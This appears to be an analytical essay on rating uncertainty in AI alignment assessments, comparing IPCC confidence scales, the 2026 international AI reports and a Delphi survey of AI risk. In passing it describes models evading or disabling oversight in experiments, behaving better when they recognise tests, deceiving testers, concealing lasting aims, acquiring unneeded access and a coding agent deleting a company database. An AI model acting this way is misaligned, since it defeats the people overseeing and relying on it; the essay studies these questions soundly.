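Suppose an alignment assessment had to rate the claim that current AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Its authors would first have to define "recognise". A model might correctly identify test prompts without any broader knowledge of its own situation, and this difference partly explains why the verdicts of Uuk and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* conflict. The narrower finding that "some AI models in use by early 2026 can identify test prompts as tests" avoids most of that conflict.

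The evidence for this wording comes from existing models, so other researchers can repeat the observations. Its main weakness is that a model may simply remember a well-known test and might miss an unfamiliar one. "Medium evidence, high agreement" would be a fair rating. The grid allows a confidence level in that cell, and "high confidence" seems defensible for a claim as modest as "some models can". A more cautious team could choose "medium confidence" within the rules.

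The finding as worded resembles criterion B, because it establishes that models can tell tests from real use but not how often they do. For a single model and a fixed set of prompts, however, researchers can count. For example, they could show a model 500 prompts from tests and 500 from real use, and ask it to sort them. Suppose it labels 400 of the test prompts as tests, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 83%, and also labels 100 of the real prompts as tests. Researchers need both counts, because a model that called every prompt a test would score 100% on the test prompts.

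That result would meet criterion D, but only for that model and those prompts. The interval covers random variation in the choice of prompts, but not a new model or a less familiar kind of test, and the traceable account would have to make that clear.

The hidden-aim threat model also depends on the claim that a model behaves better because it has recognised the test. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to evaluate a finding separately from the findings it depends on. "High confidence" that models can spot tests therefore wouldn't extend to the claim that they change their behaviour as a result, and an assessment that combined the two claims would exaggerate what researchers know.

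### Rating a forecast about power-seeking

The claim that systems trained by present methods will seek power meets all three conditions in criterion A, any one of which is enough to rule out a confidence level.

The claim that AI systems will seek power is ambiguous. "Power" could mean money, computing resources, influence over people or the ability to avoid being switched off, and an agent that asks for more computing time to finish its assigned task arguably seeks some of it. "Will" could refer to every system, most systems or one dangerous exception. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how training produces aims. Training a system on a goal may not reliably instil that goal, and it is unclear which aims the system would acquire instead. Nobody can measure the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet, and researchers dispute how far results from current models carry over to them.

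The authors could therefore not assign any confidence level, even "very low confidence". They would have to report ratings for evidence and agreement instead, probably "limited evidence, low agreement". The evidence may deserve at least "medium" if theory counts, given the arguments for instrumental convergence and the experiments in which models disabled oversight. The authors still couldn't assign a confidence level, because Criterion A applies to this kind of question however many papers people write about it.

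Criterion A does require authors to describe the main factors and indicators and, if the outcome could go either way, the conditions or evidence for each direction. For power-seeking, the factors would include whether training produces aims that last across many situations and whether it rewards systems for deferring to people. One indicator might be how often a model acquires access that its task doesn't require, when nothing in the prompt encourages it to. Many readers would find this explanation more useful than the rating.

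The authors could also divide the forecast into claims that the scales can handle:

- Some current models evade oversight in experiments that push them hard towards a goal. Researchers have observed this, so it can have a confidence level.
- A highly capable system with a lasting aim would usually benefit from more power. This is a conditional claim that depends mostly on theory, and authors could rate it separately from the question of whether such a system will exist.
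- Present training methods will produce systems with lasting aims of that kind. This claim remains under criterion A.

Someone who accepts the first two claims but rejects the third can think catastrophe is improbable while agreeing with a pessimist about nearly all the evidence. A single rating for the whole forecast would hide that agreement. But rating the claims separately also tempts writers to fill the report with well-rated findings about present models and say little about the forecast, which many funders and officials want to know about.

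Asking experts for a number doesn't solve the problem. The note allows elicited probabilities, but under criterion E authors can attach a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. An assessment could still report experts' beliefs about power-seeking if it kept them separate from its ratings of the evidence.

### What happens to uncertain findings in practice

In IPCC reports, findings rated only for evidence and agreement seldom reach the summary. Janzwood counted the certainty terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019. The summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming contained no evidence-and-agreement ratings. In the summaries on land and on oceans and ice, these ratings made up 1.5% and 0.5% of the certainty terms, although authors still used them regularly in the chapters. Terms for low certainty followed the same pattern and were nearly absent from the summaries.

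The forecast about power-seeking would be in this position. The authors Janzwood interviewed thought the summary was for robust findings, partly because space is short and partly because governments can ask why they should hear about low-confidence findings. Authors can get an exception for a finding of special interest to policymakers, but they have to fight for it. That may be tolerable in climate science, where many of the most important findings are also well supported. In alignment, the questions with the highest stakes are often among the least certain, so a summary limited to the more certain findings would leave out much of what people disagree about. An alignment panel could prevent this by requiring its summary to cover the most consequential questions, whatever their rating.

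Authors also disagree about what the ratings mean. Most of Janzwood's interviewees thought a cell in the grid more or less determines a confidence level. Two thought that by assigning a confidence level, authors also take personal responsibility for the finding instead of only describing the literature. Some teams wrote their text first and added the certainty terms afterwards. These habits may be less common elsewhere, because Janzwood interviewed only 14 people, just two of whom had worked on a physical science report, and special reports have unusually tight deadlines. The counts of terms in the summaries don't depend on the interviews.

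Miersch and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that the guidance is hard to apply and often results in confidence statements that come from expert judgement and that others could not reproduce. They want assessments of climate policies to start from systematic reviews. Medicine already has a more explicit scheme, GRADE, which the IPCC's workshop material describes as complementary to the panel's guidance. Its users consider five possible defects in a body of evidence: bias within the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness (studying something other than the thing of interest), imprecision, and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

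Alignment authors could easily adopt that list. Many deception experiments would lose marks for indirectness because they rely on strong prompting. Two teams might still disagree about how many marks to deduct, but readers could see that indirectness was the problem.

### How readers understand the words

Even if authors use the scales correctly, readers may not take the words as intended. In a study published in 2009, Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability each one conveyed. Their answers departed from the official definitions even when they had the definitions in front of them. A larger study in 2014 covered 24 countries and found that people placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the gap.

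If readers of an alignment assessment made the same mistake, they would take a "very unlikely" catastrophe to be more probable than the authors meant and a "very likely" one to be less probable. The severity of the outcome may distort their reading further. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how bad the consequences seem, and few subjects involve worse potential consequences than alignment. Alignment authors who have estimated a probability should always state the number.

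The panel's confidence levels, unlike its probabilities, are not expressed as numbers. In Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, James Painter, who has studied how journalists report climate risk, says the probabilities are easier to understand than the confidence levels but thinks readers need both. Misreading a rating of "limited evidence, low agreement" on power-seeking could be especially harmful, because an official in a hurry could take it to mean that power-seeking is improbable.

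### Whether confidence and likelihood can work together

The panel sometimes attaches both scales to one finding. In its fifth assessment, the panel judged it very unlikely, with medium confidence, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. An engineer can use a probability to calculate expected damage, but it is less clear how to use "medium confidence", because standard decision theory has no place for a second, qualitative rating of that probability.

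Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, look for a principled way to use confidence levels and probabilities together. In their scheme, assessment authors collect the probability distributions that the evidence leaves open and sort them into tiers by plausibility. For example, the most plausible tier might support statements made with medium confidence, and the larger set formed by adding the next tier might support statements made with high confidence. At each level, the assessment authors report the lowest and highest probabilities that any distribution in the set gives to the outcome.

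In their example, the medium-confidence set contains two distributions. One gives almost no chance of warming above 6°C and the other gives just under 10%, so the authors write "very unlikely (medium confidence)". The high-confidence set contains those two and three more, so its range is always at least as wide. Authors have to give up precision to gain confidence. Someone with a lot at stake could then plan for the wide range, and someone with less to lose could use the narrow one.

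*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critical comment on the scheme, objects that authors seldom have such a set of distributions to sort. Researchers have long estimated probabilities for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, but even there they have rarely combined the different lines of evidence into one distribution. There is also no accepted principle for deciding which distributions belong in which tier. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that they never committed to a single procedure for producing confidence judgements, and that the panel's sixth assessment did use a version of the one criticised.

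The reply is persuasive for quantities that scientists have modelled for decades, but the objection is much stronger in alignment. Authors could perhaps apply the scheme to how often a named model identifies tests, since several teams could produce estimates and the authors could rank them by quality. For power-seeking, there are hardly any distributions to rank. A high-confidence range would probably stretch from close to 0% to close to 100%. That would be honest, but an official would learn little more from it than from "limited evidence, low agreement".

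Mach and colleagues, several of whom helped write the 2010 note, defended its general approach in 2017. They argued that every assessment involves expert judgement and that a shared vocabulary makes authors disclose it. The scales should be compared with what authors would write without them, and by that standard the defence is good. An author who must choose between "limited" and "medium" has to commit to something that others can challenge, unlike someone who signs a loosely worded joint text.

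According to Janzwood, they also wanted to simplify the scales by abolishing confidence and merging evidence and agreement into a single scale with five levels of scientific understanding. That version looks better suited to alignment. The power-seeking forecast would rate near the bottom, and an official would be less likely to mistake "low understanding" for "low probability". But a middling score could mean either that there are few studies or that good studies conflict. A funder would want to pay for more studies in the first case and for an experiment that could settle the conflict in the second, so the traceable account would have to appear next to the rating.

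## How do the existing international AI assessments handle disagreement?

Two international bodies already assess AI for governments: the group that produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both are supposed to report where experts disagree, but on loss of control, neither rates its confidence in its findings or says how many experts hold each view.

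### Who writes the reports and who checks them

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK government chose the chair, who picks the writers; states and international organisations nominate advisers | The UN General Assembly appoints 40 members for three years |
| Who controls the text | The chair and the writers | The members |
| Outside review | Subject experts first, then the nominated advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society | None described for the preliminary report |
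| How often | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, first full report due in 2027, then yearly, with briefs in between |

The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the safety report's guiding principles, but governments have far less power over the safety report than over an IPCC summary. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, which covered the first editions, gives the chair, Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the final say on scope and wording. For the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The United States is not among the 29. The advisers gave technical feedback but did not approve the text.

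The writers consider reviewers' comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". Unlike the climate panel's rules, the process Bengio and colleagues describe does not require answering each comment or publishing the answers, so readers would probably never learn of an objection the writers rejected.

The General Assembly created the newer UN panel in August 2025, according to the United Nations, and appointed its members the following February. The members serve in a personal capacity and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Governments don't approve the panel's wording. At the launch, Bengio said that mixing science with policy preferences distorts the science, and pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

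The speed of the work has limited the checking. Ressa told reporters at the same launch that the members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones. It describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so that consultation had presumably not yet happened.

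Even a yearly report is slow for this subject. At the rates the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete would grow three- to eightfold between annual editions. The 2026 safety report uses evidence published before December 2025.

The two bodies also overlap, so agreement between them doesn't amount to two independent verdicts. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The UN panel also relies on the 2026 safety report to explain what alignment concerns are.

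### "Some experts" in the 2026 safety report

The UK government's notice on the safety report's principles, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), says the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. They should try to build consensus, but can note dissenting views if differences persist.

The 2026 section on loss of control follows the rule fairly well. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues cite six sources for the first position and four for the second, so a reader can look up who holds each.

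The assessments also explain why experts disagree. Loss of control would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and operates where it has the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues trace the overall dispute to different expectations about these three conditions. Two people may therefore dismiss the risk for different reasons. One might expect capabilities to stall, and better capability forecasts could change that person's mind. The other might trust monitoring, and would need to see evidence of systems that evade it.

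The weak point is the word "some", which could mean one expert in twenty or more than half of the field, and the section gives no numbers. Survey figures were available, for example in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The writers may have had good reasons to avoid them, because such figures depend heavily on the sample and the question, but they could have quoted a figure and described its sample. In the introduction, they write that "most experts" expect AI to keep improving, without citing a source for that count.

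The writers also don't assign confidence levels to their own findings. They write that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", a claim that governments might base decisions on. The claim concerns existing systems, so the climate panel's rules would probably allow a confidence level. Without one, readers can't tell whether the writers thought the evidence was overwhelming or merely adequate.

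The section leaves out the dispute over whether models that deceive their testers have aims of their own or are only playing a role. Bengio and colleagues define deception purely by its effect on what others believe. Both camps can accept that definition, so it is useful for describing experiments. It also lets Bengio and colleagues report the experiments without mentioning that experts draw opposite conclusions from them.

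The executive summary omits even more of the disagreement. Its paragraph on loss of control states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving, and doesn't mention that experts disagree. The paragraph on jobs begins its account of the future by stating that economists disagree. An official who read only the summary would therefore not learn that experts are also divided over loss of control. The summary could easily include this dispute, because one of the key points at the start of the loss-of-control section describes it in three sentences.

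### The UN panel's "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"

The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In a disclaimer at the front of the report, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably they meant "unanimous") and state that no member has to endorse every point.

The 40 members honestly describe how they signed the report, but they don't say which findings lacked full support or how many of them objected. At the launch, Ressa described the report differently, as "the minimum we all agree on". Taken literally, this conflicts with the members' description, because if members can reject individual points, the report may contain sentences that some of them don't believe.

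The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency, and that current oversight mechanisms can't adequately manage it. The paragraph has no references, no confidence rating and no mention of anyone who disagrees. Shortly afterward, the panel writes that "some forecasters" expect AI-written code to speed up progress, then itself asserts that this makes loss of control more likely. Someone who read only this report wouldn't learn that many experts consider such scenarios implausible.

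The two reports also differ on deception. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems do not consistently show the relevant capabilities, including deception, in deployment, and that researchers had seen rudimentary forms in laboratories. In July, the UN panel wrote that deception is "increasingly observed in practice". The only source the panel cited in that paragraph is a 2024 survey article, which is older than the safety report. The panel may have had newer cases in mind, or it may have judged the same evidence less cautiously. If both reports had used a common scale and a traceable account, readers could tell which explanation was right.

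At the launch, Bengio acknowledged more uncertainty than the printed report does. He told reporters that some researchers think AI progress has plateaued, though there is no evidence for it, that others expect the exponential trend to continue, and that governments should prepare for several scenarios. The report's list of possible trajectories has only one sequence of stages, which ends with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration". The safety report does better here, because it treats a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible up to 2030.

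The panel can handle disagreement well when it has better material. For example, it reports that economic forecasts differ by an order of magnitude and gives the figures. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates put GDP 5 to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

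It then cites a large elicitation exercise that helps to explain why people disagree. The organisers asked experts for economic forecasts under particular scenarios of AI progress. The forecasts mostly did not converge even when everyone assumed the same speed of progress, which suggests that the experts' main disagreement is not about how fast AI will advance. The panel concludes that the debate is much more about how labour markets will absorb AI than about whether AI will advance.

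When asked about economists at the launch, Bengio gave the opposite explanation, that they typically reach different conclusions because they have different pictures of where AI is going. Both explanations could be right if Bengio meant a longer period than the exercise covered, which ran to 2030. Still, this is a good example of why an assessment should measure the sources of a disagreement rather than rely on the impressions of even a very well-informed chair. Nobody seems to have given either body a similar analysis for loss of control, although the safety report's three conditions would be a natural structure for one.

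The dispute over loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of evidence gaps. The list gives seven areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs and the environment. The panel calls these areas examples, so the omission doesn't mean that it considers the question settled, but it makes loss of control look more settled than employment. The panel's topics for thematic briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. That list is open too, and a brief on loss of control would be a sensible addition, particularly if it gave rival positions and the evidence for each. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, which leaves time for outside review.

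### What the 2024 interim report did differently

Disagreement was one of the main messages of the safety report's first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Bengio wrote in the foreword that experts agreed in some areas but disagreed over the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially future systems. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with this disagreement. Experts differed over what AI could already do, how it would develop, and how likely it was to cause mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism or a loss of control.

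According to Pouget and colleagues, the interim report also included a dissent from the Irish representative on the advisory panel, who was concerned that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Readers could see who objected, which they can't from the UN disclaimer. The dissent was still rather weak, because a complaint about tone doesn't identify a finding that someone could check. A more useful dissent would have picked out a sentence and explained which evidence the writers had overrated.

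The 2026 edition still describes disputes in its chapters, but its forewords are about shared understanding and don't mention disagreement. The introduction acknowledges that contributors "differ on some points" without saying which. Part of the change may reflect real progress, since there is less to argue about once AI systems can plainly do something that people doubted. But that can't explain why the executive summary doesn't mention loss of control, on which the edition itself reports that opinion varies greatly.

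### Whether one body could do everything

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin School, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict. Governments will accept an assessment only if many countries take part, but more participants make it slower. A broad scope attracts countries that care more about AI's benefits, but it also gives participants more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed research is the safest basis for findings, but the newest data often belongs to companies.

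They proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad, multi-year process like the IPCC's, in which governments help write the conclusions. A separate, mostly scientist-led body would report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone. They suggested the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council as its host. In January 2025 the UK government agreed to keep providing the safety report's secretariat until a permanent international home was found. Its AI Security Institute was still doing so for the 2026 edition, alongside Bengio's institute, Mila.

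There are now two reports, but the UN did not create the one that Pouget and colleagues recommended. They had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and lose the political benefits of involving governments. The warning about dilution has partly come true. Loss of control gets one short paragraph of its own in a UN report that also covers farming, education and children's rights, though the wording is stronger than the safety report's. It is too early to judge whether the political benefits have been lost, because governments first discussed the panel's findings in July 2026. Bengio's case for keeping governments away from the text is good where disagreement is concerned, because a government that can bargain over each line can press to remove a scientific dispute it finds inconvenient.

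The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes letting an advisory council add footnotes with dissenting opinions to the UN panel's annual report, which a separate expert committee would draft. The council could also change the wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. The footnotes are the better half of the proposal because they would attach each objection to a particular sentence. A reader of the passage on loss of control, for example, would know that it was disputed and why. The power to amend is riskier, since it would let a council that exists partly to provide political legitimacy overrule the scientists who had weighed the evidence.

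The Singapore Consensus, first issued in 2025 and updated in 2026, avoids much of this difficulty because it is mainly about research priorities, and people can agree on what to study without agreeing on the facts. Researchers on both sides of the role-playing dispute can want better tests for deception, some to catch it and others to show that it isn't there. Their joint support helps a funder decide whether to pay for those tests, but it doesn't help a regulator judge how likely the deception is.

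## How does a Delphi panel work, and what did one find about AI risk?

A Delphi panel can show how many experts hold each view on loss of control and why, which both international assessments leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts published in June 2026, shows how well the method works on AI risk in general and how much would have to change before it could identify what alignment researchers agree on.

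### From racing tips to expert panels

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for the best way to combine the forecasts of horse-racing experts. The experts published forecasts every day, and the researchers could check them within 24 hours. Work on the Delphi method followed. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group through a series of detailed questionnaires, with controlled feedback between them.

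Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features of a Delphi panel. Experts answer separately, and the organisers don't reveal who gave which answer, so a famous professor's estimate carries no more weight than a junior colleague's. The organisers then show the experts the group's answers, usually as statistics, and ask again. At the end, they express the group's opinion as a statistic, such as the median, so nobody has to negotiate a joint text.

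*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers ask anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that interpretability tools would expose a model's hidden aim, and the middle half of the answers runs from 20% to 50%. The organisers would ask this of someone who answered 80%, but not of someone who answered 35% for bad reasons. Holding an unusual view therefore takes more effort than holding a common one. Dalkey found that opinions usually converged strongly over the rounds, but some of that convergence may be conformity rather than learning.

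RAND also published the method's harshest review. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that it might be useful only as an informal way to generate ideas. The complaint about validation is especially serious for AI risk, because nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe the next day, as they could with a horse race.

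The organisers of a policy Delphi deliberately recruit people with opposed positions and use the rounds to work out the best case for each position. The encyclopedia article *Delphi method* describes the aim as structuring and discussing diverse views. Unlike a Delphi that seeks consensus, a policy Delphi can succeed even if the answers stay far apart, as long as readers end up knowing what the dispute is about. Much of what funders want to know about alignment calls for a policy Delphi.

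### Who the 272 experts were

The study's organisers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited people by inviting experts from a list they had compiled, taking referrals from participants, letting people nominate themselves on a public form, and approaching others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the list and the referrals, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 participants may have come through the form or the networks.

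Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Of the 227 who gave an employer type, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, where a lot of alignment research takes place.

The organisers gave everyone a list of 24 risks, from toxic content to environmental harm, and asked them to rate the ones they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people claimed expertise in each risk, and 125 claimed it for misalignment. Those 125 may include policy advisers and governance specialists as well as alignment researchers. The organisers acknowledge that people may be particularly worried about the risks they have chosen to study.

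The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. In the later rounds, participants saw histograms of the group's ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. Participants could then revise their previous answers, which the organisers had already filled in. This saved time, but someone who skipped the feedback would appear to have considered it and decided not to change their answers.

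### How likely the panel thought catastrophe was

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. Under business as usual, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

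| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" covered much more than the end of civilisation, including more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. Experts were to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm by the highest level any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study. A slow accumulation of ordinary losses could therefore qualify. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would meet the threshold, even if society as a whole was better off.

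Combining the 18 figures into one would also be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but if all 18 described the same event, the chance would still be 10%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the figures up, because the categories overlap.

The ranking of the risks is less informative than the percentages. The organisers ranked the risks by average severity, and the top five were practically tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, this score weights each level of harm by its probability. Someone certain of "substantial" harm, the middle level, would therefore give the same score of 3 as someone who thought negligible harm and catastrophe equally likely, although the two would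 want very different policies.

### Where the panel agreed

The organisers tested for consensus only on two other sets of ratings, which covered how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible various groups were for addressing it. Both used a scale from 1 to 5. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. If 30 experts answered 2, 40 answered 3 and 30 answered 4, every answer would be within one point of the median, but there would be no consensus because only 40% would be equal to it.

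By this standard, experts agreed mostly at the ends of the scale. When the median rating for a group was "extremely vulnerable", they reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". In general, they considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible.

Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. The median can only be 5 if more than half the answers are 5, so a rating of "extremely vulnerable" has already almost met the 60% condition. A median of 3 requires far fewer 3s. The 90% condition has the opposite effect, because only 4 and 5 are within one point of 5, whereas 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of 3. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between 81% and 14% comes from the experts rather than the rule.

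The study also describes its rule inconsistently. The main text requires more than 60% of answers on the median, but the supplement requires more than 50%, which a median of 5 satisfies automatically. Some figure captions mention only the 90% condition. The organisers published their data, so anyone can recount the results under each version. An alignment panel should fix one rule before the first round and report how many items would pass under stricter and looser ones.

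The organisers consider the remaining disputes about vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could resolve them, but they see the disputes about responsibility as largely about values. For example, one participant kept rating governance bodies as only minimally responsible for AI fraud, arguing that nobody holds judges responsible for crimes, and more data about fraud wouldn't change that view.

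### Why the average for misalignment hides a dispute

The organisers set no consensus threshold for severity, because standard thresholds are meant for single ratings and these answers were probability distributions. That is a fair reason not to reuse the 60% rule, but they could have reported the range of the middle half of the answers, or the share of experts who gave catastrophe a probability above 10%. The study's best-known numbers are averages, reported without any test of whether the experts agreed.

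The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and the organisers name misalignment among the risks with more disagreement. They attribute this to the lack of historical cases from which to start an estimate. For dangerous capabilities, the average answer was 21.5%, and the 95% interval around that average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. By a rough calculation, an interval that wide with 100 to 120 people answering implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, so some experts must have given figures far above the average.

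The 17% for misalignment therefore shouldn't be taken as the view of a typical expert. It could come from a panel in which most people answered close to 17%, or from one in which a third answered 50% and nearly everyone else answered close to zero. An official might reasonably use the first panel's result to guide policy, while the second would mostly be a reason to find out why the two groups disagree.

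### How much the experts changed their answers

The supplement gives examples of people who changed their minds between rounds, but no overall count. At least nine of the printed comments describe raising a rating, none clearly describes lowering one, and about seven defend an unchanged rating. One person moved education from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents after reading other people's comments. Another raised scores for competition after deciding that many severe outcomes could be traced to it.

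These proportions can't show how the whole panel moved, because the organisers chose the comments for qualities such as clarity and distinct reasoning. But the one-way movement is worth checking against the full data. Experts may have learned about dangers they had overlooked, or reading a list of things that might go wrong may have made every item on it seem more likely.

None of the comments printed under misalignment describes a changed answer. One participant did respond to the AI-written summary's argument that AI systems have no true goals, calling it too human a view of agency. The participant gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task. Whatever is going on inside the agent, its subtask conflicts with what people wanted. This is a good reply to the claim that misalignment is impossible, but it doesn't address whether a system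 would conceal a lasting aim, a question many alignment researchers argue about.

### What the study can and cannot support

The misalignment item covered any AI system that acts against human goals or values. Some participants had in mind a coding agent's mistake, others a model that evades detection and attacks critical infrastructure, and one expected many narrow systems that each pursue something like profit or user engagement. These threat models have different probabilities and remedies. The item's title also referred to AI "pursuing its own goals", so anyone who thinks AI has no goals had to reject or reinterpret the item.

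The organisers reply that finer categories would have overburdened participants, which is convincing for the study they ran. Each risk required up to 30 ratings: two for severity, 14 for the vulnerability of economic sectors, and seven each for the vulnerability and responsibility of groups such as developers and users. The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight risks, so a full set of answers came to about 250 ratings. But the survey's breadth used up the participants' time. A panel on alignment could drop the sectors and use those 14 ratings for the separate steps of a threat model.

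The study is even less informative about methods. The organisers say they didn't ask which mitigations work, and "pragmatic mitigations" was deliberately vague. An expert who halved the probability of catastrophe from misalignment might have been thinking of interpretability, tighter security at AI companies or slower development. A funder can't use the fall from 17% to 9% to choose between these approaches. The organisers propose a separate Delphi on mitigations.

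When Slattery (2026) announced the results in a forum post, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader raised another difficulty by asking how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk rather than AI alone. If they barely changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. During the study, a participant had similarly asked whether "harm" meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI. The problem is worst for risks like fraud, which cost large sums before AI. It is less serious for misalignment, which can't happen without AI, though an AI system could still cause an accident that would otherwise have happened in another way.

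The organisers say the averages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it. They also acknowledge that forecasters with a track record might be better calibrated than their experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that most risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". But a safety threshold applies to how often something would happen, and nobody has shown that events to which these experts assign a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

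Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 listed authors give the bank as their affiliation. Banks use AI on a large scale, and the survey asked how responsible such users are and how vulnerable finance is. The organisers say that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data, that answers were anonymous, and that no author with competing interests worked on the design or analysis. The answers are less of a concern, because two people can hardly shift the average of a hundred. But it is still unclear what the bank's review changed in the questions. The organisers could show this by publishing the design from before and after the review.

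### What a Delphi on alignment methods would ask

A panel on alignment methods would need questions that keep the size of a risk apart from the quality of a remedy. These three would be a reasonable start:

1. "A model has an aim that its developers did not intend, and it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Before release, the developers examine it with the best interpretability tools available at the end of 2027. What is the probability that they discover the aim?"
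2. "Developers train the same model to behave honestly on every deceptive example they can construct. How good is the published evidence that this removes the deception rather than teaching the model to hide it: limited, medium or robust? Separately, what is the probability that it removes the deception?"
3. "Describe an experiment that a team could finish within a year and that could change your answer about interpretability by at least 20 percentage points. What would your answer be after each possible result?"

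Panelists answer the interpretability question on the assumption that the hidden aim exists, so people who consider such aims very unlikely can still answer it. If they give much the same probability as people who expect hidden aims, the two groups disagree about how likely such aims are, but not about how well the tool would work. For adversarial training, panelists rate the evidence and state their own belief separately, so a panel might find that nearly everyone rates the evidence as limited while their probabilities range from 10% to 80%. In that case, more experiments would be more useful to a funder than another survey.

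A policy Delphi would be most useful for the question about experiments. In the second round, the organisers could send each proposed experiment to the panellists who gave the highest and lowest probabilities and ask what they would conclude from each possible result. If a panellist who gave 15% and one who gave 70% both said that a particular result would move them to about 40%, a funder would have a strong reason to pay for that experiment.

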